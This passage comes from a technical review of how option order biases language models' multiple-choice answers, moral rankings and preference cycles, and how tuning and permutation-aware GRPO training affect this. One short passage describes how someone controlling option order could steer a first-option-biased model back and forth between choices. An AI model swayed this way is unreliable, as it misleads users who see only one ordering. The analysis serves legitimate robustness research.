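| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 2.4% | 94.9% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 3.1% | 92.8% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 25.0% | 44.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 29.7% | 35.3% | 35% |

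The paper interprets the small models' changes as random, partly because the gains and losses roughly balance. The 7B model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158. But a model biased toward the letter A could show the same balance, because when correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, shuffling moves about as many of them to A as away from it. The models also chose the five letters about equally often, which is evidence against a general preference for any letter but doesn't rule out preferences that differ from question to question.

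The paper also collected five answers to each unshuffled question, to test whether majority voting improves accuracy. These repeat runs make it possible to tell such preferences from chance. The 7B model gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of the questions. When five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ. Two unshuffled runs of the 7B model therefore disagreed, on average, on at least 0.4 × 64.7% = 26% of the questions. For the 8B model, the minimum is 22%.

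These figures are close to the 29.7% and 25.0% that changed after shuffling, which supports the paper's interpretation. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for repeated runs include every change of answer, while those for shuffling include only changes between right and wrong. For GPT-5, the minimum disagreement between unshuffled runs is 2.9%, well above the 0.5% that changed after shuffling. None of the eight models shows a clear effect of order beyond its ordinary variation, so the frontier models differ from the small ones mostly in how consistently they answer any prompt.

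### Size or accuracy?

A larger model could flip less because it favors the right answer more strongly (a larger *s*) or because the order of the options biases it less (a smaller *b*). The evidence for a larger *s* is good. Flip rates fall as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.95 across 41 models. The link also holds across different exams. Ok and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.89 between a model's flip rate on one set of questions and its accuracy on five others.

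There is little sign that option order has a weaker pull on larger models. On the law exam, the 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 made about 19 times as many errors in the original order as DeepSeek-R1 did, and about 12 times as many of its answers changed between right and wrong. The difference in errors is more than enough to account for the difference in changes. The last column of the table supports this, since DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B have higher shares than the two small models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 have lower shares, but they made only about 25 to 45 errors each over both orders.

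A better test would compare models that differ in size but are equally accurate. The results of Zheng and colleagues include a few. LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B all scored between 50.8% and 53.1% on MMLU, and their standard deviations across letters were 7.5, 8.5 and 6.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-2-13B and Falcon-40B had identical accuracy, 62.9%, and standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.8. In these comparisons, a threefold difference in size had little effect on the bias when accuracy was about equal. However, these are three old models with different training, and the measure can miss answers that change with option order.

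Two models can also answer the same question correctly with different degrees of certainty, one choosing easily and the other nearly tied between options. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compared six language models with models built specifically to choose among candidates. After reordering, four of the language models kept more of their correct answers than the specialized models did, even on questions that every model had answered correctly at first.

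Ok and colleagues found the same kind of difference within single models. They compared questions matched on whether the model first answered correctly and how often other models did. When reordering the options changed the model's answer to one question but not to another, the question with the changed answer had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 75% of the time.

Researchers would have to measure *b* at each model size to find out whether larger models also have a weaker order bias. Ok and colleagues estimated letter priors, which are close to a measure of *b*, for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they compared the priors with positional skew and not with size. It therefore remains open whether larger models have a weaker bias or only fewer questions on which the bias can decide the answer.

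## Do more capable models show fewer preference cycles, and how many come from option order?

Moral comparisons have no reference answers, but researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model might judge lying to a friend worse than breaking a promise, breaking a promise worse than reading someone's diary, and reading the diary worse than lying. These answers form a preference cycle, which no ranking of the three acts could produce. Choices that fit a ranking are called transitive.

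*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claims that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, and takes the decline as evidence that coherent values emerge as models grow. Option order complicates that interpretation because it can produce either cycles or a consistent ranking in a model that has no preference among the options.

### How option order creates cycles and rankings

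Call the three acts *a*, *b* and *c*, and suppose that the model considers them equally wrong. It still has to choose, and with probability *p* it picks whichever act comes first. A researcher asks "*a* or *b*?", "*b* or *c*?" and "*c* or *a*?", so each act comes first once. A cycle appears if the first act wins all three times or loses all three times:

P(cycle) = *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³

A model that chooses by flipping a fair coin produces a cycle in 25% of such triples. The rate rises to 36% if the model picks the act listed first with probability 0.69, and to 100% if it always picks that act.

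Now suppose the researcher works down a list and asks "*a* or *b*?", "*a* or *c*?" and "*b* or *c*?". A model that always picks the first act ranks *a* as worst, then *b*, then *c*. This ranking is transitive, but it only copies the order of the researcher's list. In this layout, a cycle requires the first act to win the first and third questions and lose the second, or the reverse, so its probability is *p*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²*p* = *p*(1 − *p*). A stronger bias therefore produces fewer cycles.

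A third possibility is to randomize the order of each pair. Each act then comes first half the time and wins half the time, no matter how strong the bias is.

| Chance that the first act wins | Cycles, circular layout | Cycles, list layout | Cycles, random order for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 69% | 36% | 21% | 25% |
| 90% | 73% | 9% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

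Following the same list order in every question can still produce a cycle when the model has mild leanings of its own. If the acts have wrongness scores of 0 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.6 for *c*, and option order adds 0.5 in favor of the first act, the log-odds for the first act are 0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 in "*a* or *b*?" and 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2 in "*b* or *c*?", so *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*. In "*a* or *c*?" they are 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so *c* beats *a*. Without the added 0.5, the scores would give a consistent ranking of *c*, then *b*, then *a*.

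Researchers can ask about each pair in both orders, then either record a tie when the verdict flips or average the two probabilities. In the example with scores, averaging means that *a* beats *b* 43% of the time, *b* beats *c* 43% of the time and *a* beats *c* 36% of the time, which restores the true ranking of *c*, *b*, *a*. For three equally wrong acts, every average is 50%. Averaging removes the effect of option order, but choices drawn at random from those averages would still form cycles in 25% of triples because the acts remain tied.

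### The original finding

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order and pooled the answers into one probability per pair. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell sharply as MMLU scores rose, and was below 1% for the largest models.

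Mazeika and colleagues pooled both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would look like one flipping coins, with a cycle rate of 25%. A rate below 1% therefore means that the largest models had strong preferences on most of these triples, but they could still be sensitive to order. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Such cases were rarer in larger models but persisted in the frontier models of the time. Outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid should also produce fewer near-ties than two moral wrongs of similar severity, although the method of selecting pairs favored close ones.

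*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in a smaller comparison. Two Llama 3 models compared written answers in varied orders, and their judgments were intransitive in 10.8% of samples for the model with 8 billion parameters and 7.6% for the one with 70 billion.

### Twenty models choosing their own tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on choices that the model then had to act on. They used twenty models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model read two questions, most of them from Quora, named the one it preferred to answer, and answered it. In another, it chose between two work assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic occupational tasks, and began the one it chose. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of tasks,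 with the order within each pair set at random.

The study analyzed the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise contests into scores. It gives every option *i* a score *β*ᵢ and assumes that the log-odds of one option beating another equal the difference between their scores. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues added a constant *α* for position. When option *i* comes first and option *j* second, the log-odds of choosing *i* are

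*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ + *α*

This is the earlier sum *s* + *b*, where the leaning *s* is the difference in scores and the push *b* is *α*. The scores and *α* are the values that best fit all of a model's choices. The study reports them in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one.

The position terms were often large. For Llama 3.3 70B, *α* was 483 points on the questions and 964 on the tasks. With two equally preferred tasks, a term of 964 implies odds of 257 to 1 in favor of the task listed first. The eleven models that always reasoned before answering, or chose when to, had an average absolute position term of 94 points on the questions and 101 on the tasks. The nine that did not reason averaged 230 and 417. These are different models, so we can't attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

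The same figures give little sign that capability by itself reduces *b*. Among the nine models without reasoning, the rank correlation between capability and the size of the position term was about −0.2 on the questions and −0.1 on the tasks. Among the eleven reasoning models, it was close to zero on the questions and about −0.5 on the tasks, which is within the range of chance for so few models. Llama 3.3 70B also had a larger position term than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in both experiments. Erratic answers complicate the comparison, because they make both *α* and the differences between scores small.

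More capable models had fewer preference cycles. On the questions, a model's score on a general capability index had a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of its cycle rate. For the tasks, correlations with six other measures of capability ranged from −0.41 to −0.63.

The position term can't be subtracted from these counts, because the corrected preferences come from fitted scores, which always rank the options and so leave no cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues therefore counted cycles in the raw choices, which still include the effect of position. As a check, they excluded every model whose position term was at least 200 points in either direction, enough for the favored position to win about 76% of the time between equal options.

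| | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycles | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Occupational tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The trend mostly remains on the questions, although the rank correlation, which is less affected by extreme models, is only −0.43 (*p* = 0.13). Little of the trend remains on the tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues acknowledge that a few weak models with strong position biases and many cycles may have inflated the task result.

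The check cannot show how many cycles come from option order. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.35, so the trend on the tasks might be as strong as before or absent. The exclusions also changed the kind of model in the sample, since all six models dropped from the question analysis answered without reasoning. The remaining models still had some position bias. To count the cycles that order causes, researchers would have to ask about every pair in both orders and see which cycles disappear.

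### Does a cycle caused by position count as incoherence?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative. They think it shouldn't matter whether a cycle comes from position bias or from inconsistent values, because the preferences are "incoherent either way".

Preference cycles caused by option order can matter in practice. Philosophers have long worried that someone could exploit an agent with cyclic preferences by selling it *b* for *a*, *c* for *b* and *a* for *c*, collecting a small fee each time. Anyone who controls the order of the options could do the same to a model that favors the first one. They would need only two options, because they could list *b* first to move the model from *a* to *b*, then list *a* first to move it back. Order also matters to a user who asks a question only once, because they get the model's answer for one order, not an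 average over both.

Mazeika and colleagues give the main reason for removing such cycles, arguing that some models express indifference by always answering "A" when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. GPT-4o, for example, picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Regardless of order, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. On this view, the model has sensible preferences and is close to indifferent at $3,000. Similarly, if someone regards three acts as equally wrong, a cycle in their forced answers doesn't show that their view is contradictory.

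Mazeika and colleagues also showed that scores fitted to the average of both orders predicted new choices better than scores fitted without averaging. This supports treating the affected pairs as near-ties. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned to signal indifference by choosing "A", because a simple bias toward "A" would affect the same pairs and also cancel out in the average.

The derivation above also shows that the unfiltered count misses some position-dependent choices. If such choices are incoherent, they are incoherent even when they happen to produce a ranking. Suppose a model always picks the first option and has no other preference. When the order of each pair is random, 25% of its triples are cycles and the other 75% look coherent. Anyone who wants to count position bias as incoherence should therefore use the flip rate, which would be 100% for this model. If the question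 is whether the model's values are consistent, the orders should be averaged before looking for cycles.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues applied a stricter test to moral judgments. Their descriptions of wrongdoing covered seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each of the six levels of severity had one description per principle, which made 21 pairs per level. They tested the two option orders separately, giving twelve sets of choices per model.

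The choice probabilities in each set were tested in three ways. The first test checked whether a single ranking could describe the choices, with the higher-ranked violation having at least a 50% chance of being chosen in every pair. The second raised that threshold to 90%. The third checked whether the probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings, as they would if the model drew one of several rankings each time it answered.

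If a model chose at random on all 21 pairs, its choices would fit a single ranking only 0.24% of the time. The five models' choices fit a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, met the 90% threshold in 8 and fit a mixture in 13. Where both option orders produced a published ranking, the last column of the table counts the pairs whose verdict changed between the two.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking (of 12) | Sets that fit at the 90% threshold | Sets that fit a mixture | Verdicts that changed with the order |
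|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 of 105 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 of 84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 37 of 42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 of 21 |

The models differ far more in the last column than in the tests of transitivity. Grok's choices fit a single ranking almost as often as DeepSeek's, but where Grok produced a ranking in both orders, the second was nearly the reverse of the first. Grok met the 90% threshold only once, at the highest level of severity in the reversed order. In the original order, 20 of those 21 verdicts were the opposite. This is the spurious transitivity of the list layout occurring in a real model, and a test that used only one order would have recorded a firm moral ranking.

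Some of these reversals involved violations that people rated well apart. At the fourth level of severity, the physical-care violation is a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, and the loyalty violation is a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team. People rated the first 3.2 out of 5 for wrongness and the second 1.9. Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven violations in the original order, but below the bake sale in the reversed order. As in other tests with fixed labels, the bias could be toward a numeral rather than a position.

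GPT-5.2 came closest to a stable ranking. It gave exactly the same ranking in both orders at two of the six levels, and no other model did so at any level. These results can't show whether size or capability explains its lead, because the five models come from five developers and differ in many ways besides size. They also can't show whether reasoning has an effect, because Wasson and colleagues ran every model without it to get the probabilities of the first token.

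When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an aggregation artifact and report that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their individual sets. In the detailed results, however, GPT-5.2 gave its averaged ranking in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

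Averaging over the two option orders cancels a consistent bias toward one position, so part of the averaged ranking may reflect real preferences that the bias had hidden. However, the models may not be ranking principles. People rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation at every level, so a model that judged only severity would also tend to rank physical care above loyalty. The average also poorly predicts what a user of Grok or Gemini will see, since each user gets only one order.

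### Cycles in Moral Machine choices

If option order were the only source of cycles, balancing it should remove them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles that remain after balancing. They took 50 types of person from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and asked seven open models which of two people the car should sacrifice. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, using random letters as labels.

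The study's measure is broader than a count of cycles. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, each at least half the time, then *a* should beat *c* at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices based on one set of scores plus ordinary random noise follow this rule. The study measured how far each model fell short of it and compared that shortfall with the one expected from a single ranking and chance. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

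Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of order and wording to rule out both as causes of the excess. The excess remained in every combination for every model. On the Moral Machine pairs, the median excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

Fixing the order doesn't remove position bias, though. Within each combination, the items followed a fixed list, which is the layout that produced a cycle from scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The pooled data are better evidence because they contain both orders equally, so a constant position bias cancels out. In nearly all cases, the study still found more violations than one ranking could explain. However, the pooled data mix the four wordings, so neither test controls for both wording and position bias. A position bias that varies from pair to pair could also survive the pooling.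 Some of the intransitivity probably has nothing to do with order, but the study doesn't establish how much.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model holds several rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next. Three rankings, each consistent on its own, are enough to produce a cycle. If the model uses *a*-*b*-*c*, *b*-*c*-*a* and *c*-*a*-*b* equally often, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each two thirds of the time. A statistical model with up to five rankings generally predicted unseen choices at least as well as a statistical model with one, and its advantage was among the largest on the Moral Machine pairs.

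Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea, and only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Option order may help explain why the two results differ, because each set used a single order and position bias could distort it. After averaging over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models did fit a mixture. But averaging can make data fit a mixture even when none of the original sets does, so this result only weakly supports the proposal.

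The number of rankings didn't fall steadily with size. The effective number, which gives less weight to rarely used rankings, was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 1.9 for the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B. It was 2.9 for Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest of the seven models, and 4.9 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 31B's one ranking protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Yet this model also showed excess intransitivity in all eight combinations of order and wording. A mixture of rankings can't explain that if the model has only one, but position bias could.

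## Do instruction and preference tuning reduce these biases or create them?

Nearly all the models people use have gone through instruction tuning, preference tuning or both. Researchers study how tuning affects order sensitivity by comparing a base model with a tuned version of it. The results are mixed, partly because the studies measure different things.

### How tuning could help or harm

Tuning could reduce order sensitivity by teaching symbol binding, the ability to connect each letter with the option printed beside it. A model that leans toward "lying is worse" must still match that option to its letter before it can answer "B". If the link is weak, the model may default to a letter it is biased toward. Tuning on multiple-choice questions could strengthen the link.

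Tuning could also teach a model biases in its data. If C is the right answer to 40% of the training questions, a model makes fewer errors in training by favoring C when it is unsure. If raters prefer cautious advice, and cautious advice often starts with "no", the model may learn to favor the word "no" whatever the question.

Tuning can also sharpen the answer distribution, pushing probabilities toward 0% and 100%. Suppose it multiplies all log-odds by five. In the lying question, where the leaning is *s* = 0.2 and the push toward the first option is *b* = 0.5, the log-odds for lying go from 0.7 and −0.3 in the two orders to 3.5 and −1.5. The table compares this near-tie with a clear case, where *s* = 3.

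| | "Lying" when listed first | "Lying" when listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, before sharpening | 67% | 43% | 24 points |
| Near-tie, after sharpening | 97% | 18% | 79 points |
| Clear case, before sharpening | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Clear case, after sharpening | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Sharpening makes the most probable answer more probable but never changes which answer that is, so a flip rate based on the most probable answer stays the same. If a study instead samples answers according to the model's probabilities, sharpening would make the measured order effect much larger on questions where the top answers are nearly tied, and smaller on questions where one answer is clearly favored. The same tuning can therefore look harmful, helpful or neutral, depending on the questions and the measure.

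### Base models and their tuned versions

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 279 tasks with fixed answers, such as yes/no or A/B/C. The models came from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families, which are now several generations old. The study used two measures of bias. The relative standard deviation measures how unevenly accuracy is spread over the possible answers, calculated as the standard deviation of accuracy across the answers divided by overall accuracy. The bias score measures how far the model's average probabilities for the answers are from equal.

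The relative standard deviation was lower for the tuned versions of Llama-2 than for the base versions, but the bias score was often higher. With no more than two worked examples in the prompt, the relative standard deviation was around 0.9 for the base versions and at least 0.6 for the tuned ones. With eight examples it fell to around 0.4, and further examples helped little.

Sharpening could produce such a rise. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 55% on every question. Multiplying the log-odds by five raises that to 73%, and the bias score goes from 0.05 to 0.23, although the model answers "yes" every time in both cases. Reif and Schwartz similarly suggest that tuned models predict some answers more confidently but not others.

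The fall in the relative standard deviation may overstate the benefit of tuning. Because the measure divides by accuracy, it falls when a model becomes more accurate, even if the spread between answers stays the same. The Llama-2 chat models had probably also seen some of the test material, since about a fifth of one collection used to tune them came from the same source as the 279 tasks.

Tuning can also have opposite effects on models of different sizes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that the spread of accuracy across answer letters was smaller in the smallest Llama-2 chat model than in its base model, but about three times as large in the largest chat model as in its base model.

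Ok and colleagues provide newer and more direct evidence. They tested 41 models, including thirteen base models with tuned counterparts from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tuned versions usually flipped less. Sharpening can't explain this, because the study recorded only the most probable letter. Higher accuracy might explain it, because more accurate models generally flip less and the study did not compare base and tuned models of equal accuracy.

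A study could easily reach the opposite conclusion from the same pairs if it used a different measure. In 30.1% of the comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, the pooled standard deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. Among comparisons where both changes were statistically clear, the share was 15.9%. For example, if tuning cuts the flip rate from 40% to 30% but doubles the positional skew from 0.10 to 0.20, the pooled score rises from 0.04 to 0.06. A researcher who looked only at that score would report more bias, even though fewer answers depended on the order.

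### Typos, sure gains and believable conclusions

Other studies have found that tuning makes models more sensitive to irrelevant features of a question, though not specifically to option order. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) altered questions from a US opinion survey in two ways. Some changes are known to sway people, such as reversing the options or starting a question with "Wouldn't you agree". Others, such as typos and scrambled letters within words, are known not to affect people's answers. Each model answered every version 50 times, with random sampling.

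The Llama-2 chat models, which had been through instruction tuning and RLHF, generally reacted less than their base models to the changes that sway people, especially changes of wording, but they reacted more to typos and scrambled letters. These meaningless changes significantly affected both the base and chat models in 29 settings. The chat model shifted more in 23 of them, and its shifts were 81% larger on average.

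Sharpening may have contributed to the larger shifts, because 50 random samples reflect a model's probabilities and not just its top answer. Sharpening alone would not explain why the same models reacted less to wording changes. The results also cannot settle how tuning affects order sensitivity. The study reversed the options but averaged the resulting shifts over all questions, so opposite position biases could cancel out.

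Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested language models for biases known from human psychology. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. Another is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is. The scores below show how much more often a model gave the target answer when the question included the feature that triggers the bias. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 is the maximum.

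| Bias | GPT-3 base model | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned with RLHF | Mistral 7B base model | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The researchers presented the choices between gambles in every order, so position bias does not explain the certainty effect here. Results were mixed for a third bias, the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes one of the other options more popular.

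The base models' near-zero scores don't necessarily mean they reasoned better. A model has to understand a conclusion before its believability can mislead it, so a model that ignores the content would also score zero. The researchers also read the base models' answers from probabilities but let the tuned models write theirs out, which makes the comparison less exact.

### The yes-no bias in moral dilemmas

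*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best evidence that tuning can create a bias in moral answers. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and the group problems included whether to save water during a drought.

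The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias than people did, a preference for doing nothing over acting. They also had a yes-no bias, a tendency to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes".

A preference for inaction and a bias toward the word "no" look the same in a question like "Should I report my colleague?", because answering "no" also means doing nothing. Reversing the question to "Should I keep quiet?" separates them. Let *t* be the model's leaning toward reporting, including any preference for inaction, and let *n* be its bias toward the word "no". The log-odds of "yes" are *t* − *n* for the original question and −*t* − *n* for the reversed one.

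With *t* = 0.3 and *n* = 0.8, the log-odds are −0.5 and −1.1. The model answers "no" to both questions, so it advises the user against reporting and then against keeping quiet. A stronger preference for inaction would lower *t* and make reporting less likely under both wordings, but it couldn't produce contradictory advice without the push toward "no".

Omission bias could reflect a model's moral views, even if those views are mistaken. Someone can consistently believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and would then favor inaction however the question is phrased. But no moral view can justify answering "no" to both questions about the colleague. People in the studies also showed some omission bias, but no general tendency to answer "no".

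The second study, with 474 new participants, tested this by rewording the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again showed both biases, while the human answers stayed relatively stable. An earlier version of the work by Cheung and colleagues reports 490 participants and one exception among the models, GPT-4o, which did not tend to answer "no". The third study used everyday conflicts, such as disputes about helping a roommate, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models showed both biases there too.

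In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. Neither the pretrained version nor Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had either bias. Further training therefore doesn't have to produce these biases, and the likely cause is something specific to the chatbot training. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues warn that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI."

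This is strong evidence for Llama 3.1, but it covers only one family of models, and GPT-4o appears to be an exception, which suggests that chatbot tuning does not always have this result. The pretrained model may also have been less consistent than its lack of overall bias implies, since a bias toward "no" on some dilemmas can cancel a bias toward "yes" on others. The word "no" itself may not be the cause, because it is also the last option printed, as Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

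### Supervised tuning or preference tuning?

Maier's explanation concerns people's ratings of a model's responses, so it points to preference tuning. The Llama comparison can't confirm this because Meta tuned the chatbot version on both example responses and preferences. Ok and colleagues also compare base models with finished releases, without separating the stages of tuning.

Tjuatja and colleagues partly separated the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF by including Solar, a version of the largest Llama-2 model with instruction tuning but no RLHF. They saw no clear effect of instruction tuning alone, so they attributed the chat models' behavior to RLHF. But Solar and the chat models learned from different instruction data, which could hide a general effect of instruction tuning.

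Itzhak and colleagues' results for the GPT-3 series allow a similar comparison. Most of the belief bias appeared in the instruction-tuned model, while the certainty effect nearly tripled in the model that also had RLHF. This suggests that the two stages can introduce different biases, if OpenAI changed nothing else important between the releases. Neither study shows how preference tuning alone affects the flip rate when options are reordered.

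The evidence on supervised tuning is clearer, because researchers have applied it directly to multiple-choice questions. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, trained two Llama-2 models to answer MMLU questions with the correct letter. They then tested the models with all the correct answers moved to a single letter, repeating this for each letter. Both models were still biased after the training. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 65.7% with the answers at A and 45.6% with them at B. The 13-billion-parameter model had the opposite preference, scoring 54.8% at A and 64.6% at B.

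Xue and colleagues suspect that uneven training data contributed. When they trained the models on CommonsenseQA, whose correct answers are spread about equally over five letters, moving the answers changed accuracy by an average of 1.3 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger. On MMLU, where the letters were less balanced, the averages were 7.7 and 3.8. However, the models also chose their most frequent answer, judged by content, in about 93% of all possible orders on CommonsenseQA, compared with about 80% on MMLU. CommonsenseQA may therefore have had fewer questions on which the models rated two options almost equally, which could explain some or all of the difference.

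### Training a model to ignore the order

Xue and colleagues tried to strengthen symbol binding by training the models to produce both the letter and the text of the option. This helped the smaller model on MMLU but not the larger one. Their full method also gives extra weight to the letter and trains the model against false pairings, such as the letter B followed by the text of a wrong answer. The full method cut the average change in accuracy on MMLU from 7.7 to 2.7 points in the smaller model and from 3.8 to 3.0 in the larger.

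They take this as evidence that better binding reduces bias. But their measure of binding is the share of orders in which a model picks its most common choice, so it is itself a measure of order sensitivity. A model that binds letters perfectly but is undecided about the content would also score badly.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, directly reward consistency across orders. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same prompt several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

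Ordinary GRPO can fail to correct even an extreme position bias. Suppose a model compares two responses and always picks the first. When the better response comes first, all its answers are correct and earn the same score. When the order is reversed, they are all wrong and again earn the same score. GRPO compares answers only within one order, so no answer is above or below average and the model learns nothing. The permutation-aware version avoids this by comparing answers across orders:

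1. The researchers write each question in several orders. They use both orders for two options, and the four rotations plus the full reversal for four options.
2. The model answers every version several times, and a program translates each letter back into the content it stood for.
3. Each answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. Each answer earns another +1 or −1 for consistency. With two options, the program pairs an answer from one order with an answer from the other, and both gain a point if they chose the same content. With four options, an answer gains a point if it matches the most common choice across all orders. If there is a tie for the most common choice, every answer loses a point.
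5. The program subtracts the average score over all orders from each answer's total score *r* and divides by the standard deviation. The result, (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

When a model always picks the first response, its correct answers in one order now score above the average and its wrong answers in the other order score below it. Training therefore encourages picking the first response in one order and discourages it in the other, and the model can answer correctly in both orders only by attending to the content.

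With two options, the consistency reward can make a consistently wrong answer score as well as a correct answer that changes with the order. A correct answer that becomes wrong when the options are reordered earns 1 − 1 = 0, and an answer that is wrong in both orders earns −1 + 1 = 0. The reward for correctness has to make up for this. When the answers in both orders are correct, each earns 2 points.

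Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models on MMLU questions and on pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared. They then tested the models on seven other sets of questions, with the options in every possible order. Their main comparison is between the original model answering directly and the trained model reasoning first, so it mixes the effects of training and reasoning. A separate test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct allows a fairer comparison. In the table's first four rows, which involve two options, consistency is the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. In the other rows, it is the average share of the 24 orders in which the model gave its most common answer.

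| Test | Original, direct answer | Trained, direct answer | Original, with reasoning | Trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 85.5% | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 82.3% | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% | 80.1% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 89.9% | 84.2% | 92.9% |
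| TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 74.3% | 81.9% |

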